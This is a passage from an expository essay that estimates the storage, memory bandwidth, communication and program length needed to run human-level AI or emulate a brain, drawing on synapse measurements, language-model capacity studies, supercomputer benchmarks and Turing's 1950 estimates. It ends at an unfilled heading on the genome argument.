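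Using a threshold of 76% instead of 69% makes little difference, giving 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A synapse takes time to reach this precision because many of the spikes that arrive release no neurotransmitter. Even if half of them succeed, the synapse must average over about 145 spikes to set its size this precisely, and if a tenth succeed it needs about 1,300. Because release is so unreliable, a single spike also cannot reveal the stored strength.

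At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold about 59 terabytes, a little over half of Moravec's figure. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the capacity much higher, at around a quadrillion bytes, which would require 80 bits per synapse. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* reports that hippocampal synapses had been assumed to hold one or two bits, so 4.7 bits is a two- to fivefold increase rather than a tenfold one.

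Three of the same researchers later reanalysed the main block of tissue with a different method. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads by size into non-overlapping bins, using the ten matched pairs to set the bin width. The spine heads filled 24 bins, with a standard error of about five. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold log2 24, or 4.59 bits. Some sizes were more common than others, which makes a synapse's size more predictable and lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

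The figures of 4.7 and 4.1 bits come largely from the same small sample of rat tissue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) covers several mammals and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or four to ten distinguishable states. For rat hippocampus it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from earlier results to the method of estimation. Even at 1.9 bits per synapse, the human brain could store about 24 terabytes. Differences in bits per synapse therefore can't explain why estimates of memory differ by many orders of magnitude.

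Adding up synapses may still overstate the total, because some synapses duplicate each other. Two synapses that always have the same strength, like the matched pairs Bartol's team used to measure precision, hold 4.7 bits between them, not 9.4. Nobody knows how common such duplication is across the brain. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, as opposed to its spikes, and derives one for simple model networks, with formulas for single connections, pairs and larger groups.

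The sum could also be too low, because it counts only the strengths of synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) also counts the information in where a synapse grows. If a new synapse could have formed on any of n targets, its location holds up to log2 n bits. With 1,000 targets, that is 10 bits, twice as much as the strength holds. These limits are for an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse, but the brain has to recover memories through the firing of its neurons and may recover much less.

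### What people retain

Another approach estimates storage from the information that passes through the brain in a lifetime. The highest such estimate, about 10^20 bits, comes from von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that this figure covers all the nerve impulses in the brain during a lifetime. Von Neumann's rate of 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second over 60 years (2 × 10^9 seconds) gives about 3 × 10^20 bits. Treating this as the size of memory assumes that the brain stores every impulse permanently. Each of 10^14 synapses would then need to hold about three million bits.

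In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information a normal adult has retained from experience. According to Merkle, Landauer analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. In many of the experiments, a second group took the test without having seen or heard the material, which showed how much people could guess.

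The difference in scores converts into bits. Someone who could only guess among four answers before studying, and always picks the right one afterwards, has retained two bits. Landauer divided the amount retained by the time spent studying and found a rate of about two bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that comes to about 3 × 10^9 bits, or 370 megabytes. He also made estimates from rates of forgetting and from the demands of tasks that rely on memory. All his estimates were around 10^9 bits, which Alan Turing had thought in 1950 would be enough storage for a conversational machine.

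Merkle considers the result accurate to within about a factor of ten. It leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and a test can detect only the memories its questions ask about. Those omissions would have to raise the total more than 100,000-fold to bring it near 59 terabytes.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made a narrower estimate, which was also small, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They added up the information an English speaker must learn about the language's sounds, words, word frequencies and grammar. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, mostly for word meanings and very little for grammar. To learn that much in 18 years, a person would have to take in nearly 2,000 bits a day, which is well within Landauer's rate.

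### Byrnes's ten gigabytes

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated the brain's stored information by comparing it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020:

1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and Byrnes guesses that they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as any one person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. A person's share is then about one gigabyte, or roughly 10^10 bits.
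3. At least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10^11 bits.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, Byrnes calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes. He thought this rate was, if anything, too high. It is 50 times Landauer's rate and ten times the figure of about 10 bits per second that *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) gives for human behaviour.

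Byrnes points out that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact that enters into a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. This could explain why a brain would use that many synapses for one bit. His clearest case is the visual cortex. An image-recognition network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere, but each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn its own. This duplication explains only part of the gap between the number of synapses and the number of bits stored, since the visual cortex is just 18% of the neocortex.

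One commenter on the post objected that the argument is circular because it assumes a 2022 language model already contains everything needed for human-level language. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI, doubted that GPT-3 could know 100 times as much as a person when people are more capable. Byrnes answers that people are better at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thinks depends mostly on how they learn rather than how much they have stored. He also asks what hundreds of gigabytes of other information could consist of. Engineers have built programs that recognise speech, analyse images or control a robot's limbs at least decently, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte.

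In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of memory savants. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that that much English text, efficiently compressed, would take about three gigabytes, roughly ten times Landauer's figure for a lifetime. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows whether he stored only the words or detailed images of the pages. His case is better evidence of the brain's capacity than of how much an ordinary adult stores. A limit of 100 gigabytes is still only about 0.01 bits per synapse.

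### Bits per parameter

Researchers can control exactly what data an artificial network is trained on and measure how much it retains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random data. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log2 2,048, or 11, bits of information. Because the data had no pattern to learn, a model could predict a sequence only by memorising it.

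If a model assigns probability p to the correct token, someone with the model needs only −log2 p more bits to specify that token. When p is one half, this is one bit, so the model has stored the other ten of the token's 11 bits. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over a whole dataset, then repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. They took this plateau as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training doesn't always find the best solution, so the true capacity could be higher. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no data.

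Earlier results were lower. Theorists had found that a single-layer network can store up to two bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also found two bits, using models trained on invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times. They estimated that a model with seven billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the range as two to four bits, and uses tests of factual knowledge to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. But the figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

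These measurements support the first step of Byrnes's argument. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes, not far below his guess of 100. The measurements don't help with the second step, because they can't show how much of that capacity GPT-3 filled with the sort of knowledge people have, or how much of that knowledge one person has.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a network takes up more memory than the information in it. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At best, then, about a quarter of the memory holds information, so 10 gigabytes of knowledge would need about 40 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes started from the size of a compressed network, so his figure may already include some of this overhead. Landauer's figure of 370 megabytes doesn't, but quadrupling it gives only about 1.5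 gigabytes.

### Why a learner may need spare capacity

Dividing each estimate by 10^14 synapses puts them all on one scale.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits in total | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | Every nerve impulse in a lifetime | 10^20 | 1,000,000 |
| Moravec | Assumed states of synapses | 8 × 10^14 | 8 |
| Bartol and colleagues | Measured sizes of synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | 4.7 |
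| Byrnes, 2024 | Upper limit on knowledge, allowing for savants | 10^12 | 0.01 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Knowledge, by comparison with GPT-3 | 10^11 | 0.001 |
| Landauer | What people retain | 10^9 | 0.00001 |

The measured synapses could hold several hundred thousand times as much as Landauer's volunteers would retain in a lifetime. Landauer speculated that this excess capacity lets people recall facts flexibly and creatively.

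Byrnes gave a more specific reason in a second correction to his post, where he admitted he had been careless about the difference between capacity and stored information. A learner doesn't know in advance which ideas will turn out to be right, so it may have to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses and adjust its confidence in each as evidence comes in. A child who hears a new word, for example, might need room for several possible meanings until later sentences rule out all but one. Byrnes thinks this could explain why engineers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

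The reader who had accused Byrnes of assuming his conclusion thinks capacity is the more relevant number, because spare room helps a system learn even if its knowledge could be compressed into a small copy. The reader bases this partly on a mathematical theory of learning in networks of unlimited capacity. Byrnes accepts that a human-level system must keep learning while it works, but he guesses that unlikely hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the spikes arriving at synapses. For everything else, the system could consult a much smaller store of its current beliefs.

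Extra capacity doesn't guarantee better learning. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full, and only then began to learn general patterns that helped with new text. One explanation is that a full model can save space only by finding what its examples have in common. Large commercial models are trained far past the point where they fill up. One with eight billion parameters can hold about 3 × 10^10 bits but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 500 for every bit of capacity.

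The two numbers imply very different amounts of hardware. Ten gigabytes fits on a single RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. The 100 gigabytes of Byrnes's revised limit would need five, although he says the revision hardly changed his view that one gaming PC is probably enough. If capacity matters instead, he thinks the requirement could be 10 to 100 terabytes, or roughly 400 to 4,000 cards. Cannell estimates that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than computing speed.

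### Memory in use during a run

A running system also needs memory for whatever it is working on. Most language models are transformers, which look back over the earlier tokens each time they produce a new one. In every layer, the model turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information the token passes on. To avoid recalculating the keys and values at every step, the program stores them all in the KV cache.

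GPT-2 XL, whose parameters OpenAI published in 2019, shows how quickly the cache grows. By the figures in Morris and colleagues, the model has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 numbers and 1.56 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

- Parameters: 1.56 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.1 gigabytes
- Cache for one token: 2 lists × 48 layers × 1,600 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.3 megabytes
- Cache for 1,024 tokens, the longest text the model accepts: about 315 megabytes

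The cache for one full-length text is a tenth of the size of the model. All users can share one set of parameters, but each text needs its own cache, so the caches for ten such texts are together as large as the model. A model of the same design that could process 100,000 tokens would need 31 gigabytes of cache for one text of that length. Many later models reduce the cache size by sharing keys and values among several parts of a layer.

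Running many processors in parallel can also take extra memory. Another reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of a program that analyses one small patch of the retina's output. The program needs to be stored only once on disk, but for many processors to handle all the patches at the same time, each needs a copy nearby.

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need little working memory compared with its long-term store. He argues that the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons, so a program could record how long ago each one fired without using too much space. But at one byte per neuron, that record alone would take 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything the brain has learned. A program that reproduces the brain's algorithm without copying individual neurons might not need such a record.

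## How fast data must move

A computer with enough processing power and storage can still be too slow if its processors have to wait for data. Suppose a program must read 10 gigabytes, Byrnes's first estimate of how much a brain has learned, at every step. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 reads about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so each step takes at least a hundredth of a second, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

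That delay comes from memory bandwidth, and extra hardware can shorten it. If eight V100s share the 10 gigabytes, each reads only its own part, which takes about a thousandth of a second. But the cards must also exchange results, and interconnect bandwidth limits how fast they can do so. A V100 sends data to other chips at about 3 × 10^11 bytes per second, a third of the speed at which it reads its own memory. Latency adds a further delay to every exchange, however little data it carries. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives about 10 microseconds for eight linked processors to combine their results. If a step needs 100 exchanges one after another, latency adds another thousandth of a second, and buying more cards doesn't reduce it.

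Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, more than 60,000 times as much. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith that the brain stores long-term memory in the same place it computes. A conventional computer separates the two, so it may have large overheads when it imitates a brain.

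### Ten bits per second

"Bandwidth" sometimes means the rate at which a person can turn thought into action. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate this rate at about 10 bits per second for tasks as different as typing, perceiving and memorising. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure for typing is the number of characters per second times the information in each character, which is low in ordinary text because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess. A fast typist who types ten characters a second, at one bit per character, produces 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't raise the figure, because it doesn't change the text.

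The figure of 10 bits per second therefore leaves out nearly all the signals inside the brain. The chess computer Deep Blue usually had a few dozen legal moves to choose from, so each move carried only about five bits, but choosing it took the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. A person's 10 bits per second likewise depend on 10^13 or more spikes arriving at synapses every second, so a machine that could move only 10 bits per second between its parts could not do the same work.

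### The brain's traffic in TEPS

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates the brain's internal traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS measures how fast a machine can follow the links (edges) that join points (nodes) in a large graph.

AI Impacts measured communication because it suspected that the brain is limited more by communication than by calculation. Large computers often are too, because doubling the number of processors more than doubles the number of connections needed to keep them all in quick contact. AI Impacts also estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy on communication, and evolution would presumably have reduced that use if the extra communication had not been worth the energy.

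Carlsmith cites a finer breakdown for the cortex, in which spikes use about 16% of the energy, keeping neurons at their resting voltage uses 15%, and synapses use 44%. Communication could account for a sixth of the energy or more than half, depending on how one classifies synapses, which pass signals on and weight them in a single process.

There was also a practical reason, which is that researchers can count spikes without knowing how many operations each one is equivalent to, a number on which estimates of FLOP/s disagree. AI Impacts also expected special-purpose chips to speed up communication much less than arithmetic, though it did not investigate this.

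The TEPS benchmark comes from Graph 500, a ranking of supercomputers. The computer builds a large random graph and picks 64 starting nodes. From each one it runs a breadth-first search, visiting the node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. The score is the number of edges followed per second. The search involves hardly any arithmetic, but the next node could be anywhere in the machine's memory, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

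Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain. AI Impacts instead treats neurons as nodes, synapses as edges, and each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The Sequoia supercomputer, then the fastest computer on the benchmark, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top.

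Computing power then cost about $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS, so matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts asked when the price would fall to $100 an hour, roughly the wage of a well-paid person. It assumed that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years. Grace (2015) called this assumption a "fairly wild guess" in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. At that rate, the low estimate would take about seven years (4 × log10 47) to fall 47-fold to $100, and the high estimate would take about thirteen years to fall 1,700-fold. The predicted date was therefore between 2022 and 2028.

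### What the comparison assumes

Most of the range comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by less than a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that the average firing rate across neurons equals the average across synapses. If the neurons that fire most often have more synapses than the others, the true traffic is higher than calculated, and if they have fewer, it is lower.

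AI Impacts treats following one edge as equivalent to one spike. A spike might carry more information, because its exact timing could matter. But doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit per spike, and one author of the page expected the difference to be less than a factor of two. The estimate also ignores signals that stay inside a neuron, such as those in dendrites. If the model has to reproduce those as separate messages, the requirement goes up.

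The two graphs also have different shapes. The largest benchmark graphs had about 2 × 10^12 nodes with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts argues that this difference matters little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the number of edges. Random graphs should also be harder to handle than the brain, because many of the brain's connections may be short, in which case a computer could keep neurons that often signal to each other close together in memory.

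Applying this to machines is less certain, because a computer built differently might be limited by something else even if communication limits the brain. AI Impacts presents its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of its neurons' connections and firing, but a program that did the brain's work in another way might need less.

Computers have since moved well into the brain's range. Fugaku led the June 2025 ranking with 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS on 152,064 nodes, according to Indian Defense News' *Japan's FUGAKU Retains First Place In Worldwide Supercomputing Rankings* (2025). NVIDIA took first place in November 2025 with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, about 17 times Sequoia's score, using a commercial cluster of 8,192 of its H100 processors. That is 5 × 10^10 TEPS per processor, and at that rate the brain's range corresponds to between 360 and 12,800 H100s. If neurons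 fire 0.29 times per second, as the brain's energy budget suggests, the range narrows to between 1,000 and 1,900.

The record run searched a graph with 3.5 × 10^13 edges, between a fifth and a ninth of the number of synapses in a brain. It shows that existing machines can reach the brain's rate of traffic, though on a smaller network. The run did not measure price, which was the subject of the 2015 prediction.

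### From communication to computing power

Carlsmith briefly considers estimating the brain's computing power from its communication. Paul Christiano suggested to him that a spike carries about 10 bits. A neuron that fires about once a second, with timing that matters to the millisecond, has 1,000 possible moments to fire in each second, and log2 1,000 is about 10. On that basis, Christiano estimated 10^11 bytes per second of short-distance traffic, in which each neuron can reach about ten million others nearby, and 10^9 bytes per second across the whole brain.

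These figures look far smaller than AI Impacts' because they count each spike once, when the neuron sends it, while AI Impacts counts it at each of the thousand or more synapses where it arrives. Either count may affect how much data a computer must move. One message can be enough to report a spike to another chip, but that chip must then look up and update every synapse the spike reaches.

By Christiano's estimates, a V100 has about ten times the brain's short-distance bandwidth and 300 times its long-distance bandwidth. If bandwidth were the only feature anyone could measure, the best guess would be that the two are roughly comparable in other respects, which would put the brain's computing power at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But other features, such as memory, can also be measured, and they change this estimate. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses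 would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which have correspondingly more FLOP/s.

Another version uses the ratio of computing to communication in real machines. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The result depends heavily on which machines are compared. Fugaku, with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, has a ratio of about 2,000, which would raise the estimate three- or fourfold. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because he did not investigate them much. He also notes that the ratio has changed over time and that evolution and chip designers faced different constraints.

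### What limits brain simulations

Large simulations give more direct evidence, because their builders find out which resource runs short. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two simulations close to human scale. In 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues published a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge and fire at a threshold. It ran on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time.

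The simulation was probably slowed by synapses, data movement or other overheads rather than by updating such simple neurons. Updating a neuron of this type usually takes at most 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so updating 68 billion of them in real time would take less than 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The K computer could perform 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). They used brain scans to set the density of neurons in each small block of tissue and the probability of connections between blocks. The simulation had between a seventh and a quarter of the synapses that AI Impacts estimates for a real brain. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, with average firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes per second.

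*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a preprint by Lu's team, identifies memory size and the bandwidth of memory and communication as the bottleneck, rather than computation. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, which gave the whole cluster about 224 terabytes, or less than five bytes per synapse. The team wrote a program that divided the neurons among the GPUs to balance the load and send as few signals as possible between them.

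The high firing rates account for only part of the slowness. At 30 spikes per second, the cluster handled about 1.2 × 10^13 arriving spikes per second of actual running time, not far below the bottom of the brain's range. Even so, lowering the firing rate to a realistic one spike per second would probably not bring the model close to real time. When the rate rose about fourfold, from 7 to 30, the slowdown less than doubled, and a straight line through those two points gives a slowdown of about 50 at one spike per second. If this estimate is right, most of the delay comes from work the cluster does at every time step, whether or not neurons fire.

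Neither simulation shows how much bandwidth human-level intelligence needs. Both have roughly the right number of neurons, but the cerebellum model's main test was a reflex eye movement, and Lu's team tested theirs against brain scans and people's emotional ratings of pictures.

### Two scenarios for whole brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate what it would take to run an emulation in real time at two levels of detail. Their simpler scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and divides each neuron into five compartments. Its synapses have a pool of resources that runs down with use and recovers afterward.

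In both scenarios, a simulation of a worm or fly brain fits on a single modern GPU. In the complex scenario, a mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster, and a human brain needs one close in capability to Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s for training language models. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that these figures assume the connections between chips are fast enough, which they may not be. They cite a 2014 study that found interconnect bandwidth was a key bottleneck for spiking simulations, and a 2020 study that found memory bandwidth and interconnect latency were the main limits for every type of neuron model it examined.

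The difficulty comes largely from updating everything at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. Take 10^14 synapses with a single 32-bit number, or four bytes, for each:

- Storage: 10^14 × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^14 bytes, or about 13,000 V100s
- Reading every synapse 10,000 times per second: 4 × 10^18 bytes per second, or about 4 million V100s
- Reading a synapse only when a spike arrives, once per second on average: 4 × 10^14 bytes per second, or about 400 V100s

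If synapses are updated at fixed intervals, memory bandwidth is the binding requirement by a factor of 300. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which makes storage the binding requirement instead. The figure of 400 cards is optimistic, because spikes arrive at scattered addresses and memory fetches scattered data more slowly than sequential data. But even ten times as many cards would be fewer than storage requires.

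Data must also move between the cards. In this example each neuron has about 1,000 synapses, and if they are scattered at random over 13,000 cards, nearly every one is on a different card, so each spike needs about 1,000 messages. At eight bytes per message, every card receives about 6 × 10^10 bytes per second, a fifth of what a V100 can exchange with other chips over its fastest links. Links between machines are slower, so it helps to keep densely connected neurons on the same card, as Lu's team did. Latency also matters if the model has to run in real time. Each time step of 0.1 milliseconds must then finish within 100 microseconds, and a single exchange among eight GPUs takes 10 microseconds.

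Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven methods also cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still update at fixed intervals. Some chips already work this way. The largest system they mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 1% of the brain's neurons and 0.1% of its synapses. Software for ordinary GPUs mostly lacks event-driven methods. The savings also shrink in dense networks that fire often, where tracking events can take as much work as updating everything.

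### Producing text one token at a time

Language models meet the memory limit in a simple form. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, because the next one depends on it. A processor's fastest memory, on the chip itself, is usually too small to hold all the parameters, so the processor fetches them again from its main memory for every token. The speed for a single text therefore has a ceiling:

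tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

GPT-2 XL has 3.1 gigabytes of parameters at 16 bits each, and all of them must be read to generate each token. A V100 can read about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it can generate at most 10^12 ÷ (3.1 × 10^9), or about 320, tokens per second. Near the end of a full-length text, it must also read about 0.3 gigabytes of cached keys and values per token, which lowers the maximum to about 290. The arithmetic takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the V100 could calculate 32,000 tokens per second if the data arrived in time, but it has to wait for data and about 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

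The usual remedy is batching, which processes many users' texts together so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each text. But each text has its own cache, which must also be read. A V100 has about 30 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and the caches of 85 full-length texts. Reading all of that takes 0.03 seconds, so the card produces about 2,800 tokens per second in total, nearly ten times as many as without batching. Each user, however, gets only 33 tokens per second, fewer than without batching.

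A model generates a single text faster if it reads fewer bytes per token. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes read. Sparse models reduce them further by dividing their parameters into groups called experts and sending each token to only some of them. The reader who told Byrnes that a gaming card had a hundredth of the bandwidth it needed was making the same kind of calculation for a model the size of a brain.

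Spreading the model over several cards also helps, until delays in communication between them limit the gain. With GPT-2 XL divided among eight V100s, reading the parameters takes 0.4 milliseconds per token instead of 3.1. But the cards must combine their results about twice in each of the model's 48 layers. At 10 microseconds each, those 96 exchanges add almost a millisecond. The total is about 1.35 milliseconds, or 740 tokens per second, so eight times the hardware gives only 2.3 times the speed. Larger models gain more from this, because reading their parameters takes longer while the minimum delay per exchange stays the same.

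### Spreading one training run over many chips

Training avoids the wait between tokens because the whole text is known in advance, so the model can process millions of tokens in one batch before it updates its parameters. Its limits come from dividing a single run among enough chips to finish in a reasonable time.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with d rows and d columns takes about d³ multiplications and additions but moves only about 3d² numbers. If the work is split into eight pieces by halving d, each piece has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the data moved per operation doubles. As a training run spreads over more chips, the pieces shrink until the chips spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

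Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a training run could get in three months on 2024 hardware. Above about 10^28 FLOP, bandwidth limits start to leave much of the arithmetic capacity idle. Specialised high-bandwidth links between machines raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Latency makes runs above about 10^31 FLOP impossible in that time, however many chips are used.

Too little bandwidth makes a run inefficient, but adding chips can still speed it up. If a cluster had eight times as many chips, each working at half the previous efficiency, it would still get four times as much done. Too much latency can prevent any further speedup, because the chips are already waiting on a fixed sequence of steps and any added chips would have to wait for the same steps.

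Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a simple version of the latency limit for a model with N parameters and L layers, trained for a time t on batches of b tokens:

1. Each piece of work must last at least as long as the delay t_L before the next one can start. This caps the number of useful chips, and with it the arithmetic that the cluster can do in the time available, at N × (b ÷ 4L) × (t ÷ t_L) steps, where each step is one multiplication and one addition. Bigger models and batches provide more work to share out, while extra layers add more waiting.
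2. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes three steps per parameter, so the whole run needs 60N² steps.
3. The largest possible model is the one for which the two amounts are equal, which gives N = bt ÷ (240 L t_L).

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 1.5 × 10^14, which is coincidentally close to the number of synapses in a brain. Training a model of this size takes about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Because training compute grows with the square of N, a threefold error in the batch size changes this estimate ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

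Batch size is the most uncertain input. Each update depends on an average over the batch, and beyond a certain size more examples barely improve the average, so a larger batch adds computation without reducing the number of updates needed. That critical size seems to grow as models improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. The main estimate assumes that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, while one published measurement gives roughly the cube root. Under the more optimistic assumptions, the threshold at which efficiency falls could be about a thousand times higher. Faster connections would help less. Cutting the delay tenfold, which is close to the most that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think possible with anything like present technology, would raise the latency limit a hundredfold.

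In late 2024 the largest training run used about a hundredth of the 10^28 FLOP at which efficiency starts to fall. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, which would close that gap around the end of 2027. A developer could also train for longer. In the formula for the latency limit, doubling the training time from three months to six allows four times as much training compute, though the result comes later.

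## How long the program must be

Computing speed, memory and bandwidth are properties of the machine, while the fourth requirement, description length, is the size of the machine's program before any learning. The best-known estimates for a human mind are based on the size of the human genome. They range from about ten megabytes to a few hundred, a tiny fraction of the terabytes that the brain's synapses could hold.

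### Why there is a ceiling but no exact figure

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A computer can find increasingly tight upper bounds on K(x) by running all possible programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and noting the length of each one that prints x and stops. The shortest length found so far will eventually equal K(x), but nobody can tell when that has happened, because some shorter programs will still be running and there is no general way to know whether a program will ever stop. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls such quantities *semi-computable*, meaning that a program closes in on the answer but may never finish.

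No program can calculate the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. The extended program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs, because one can always choose a higher threshold.

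The same holds for a mind: a working example gives a ceiling, but failure to find a shorter program doesn't establish a floor.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was writing the program. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of the brain's storage held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the game well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

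Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He concluded that about sixty people could do the job in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The sum works only if nobody ever takes a day off. With 250 working days a year, the job needs eighty people.

The 10^9 digits include both the initial program and everything else the machine has to know. Turing separated the two by suggesting that programmers write a "child machine" and educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. Experimenters would try one child machine after another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because they could trace the cause of a weakness and choose a change likely to fix it. Turing gave no length for the child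 program and left open how much knowledge of logic it should start with.

Later authors have sometimes misread Turing's numbers. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed limiting an AI system's memory for safety, and cited Turing as estimating that 10^7 digits would be enough to pass his test. Turing had said only that engineers could already build a store of that size.

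### The genome argument

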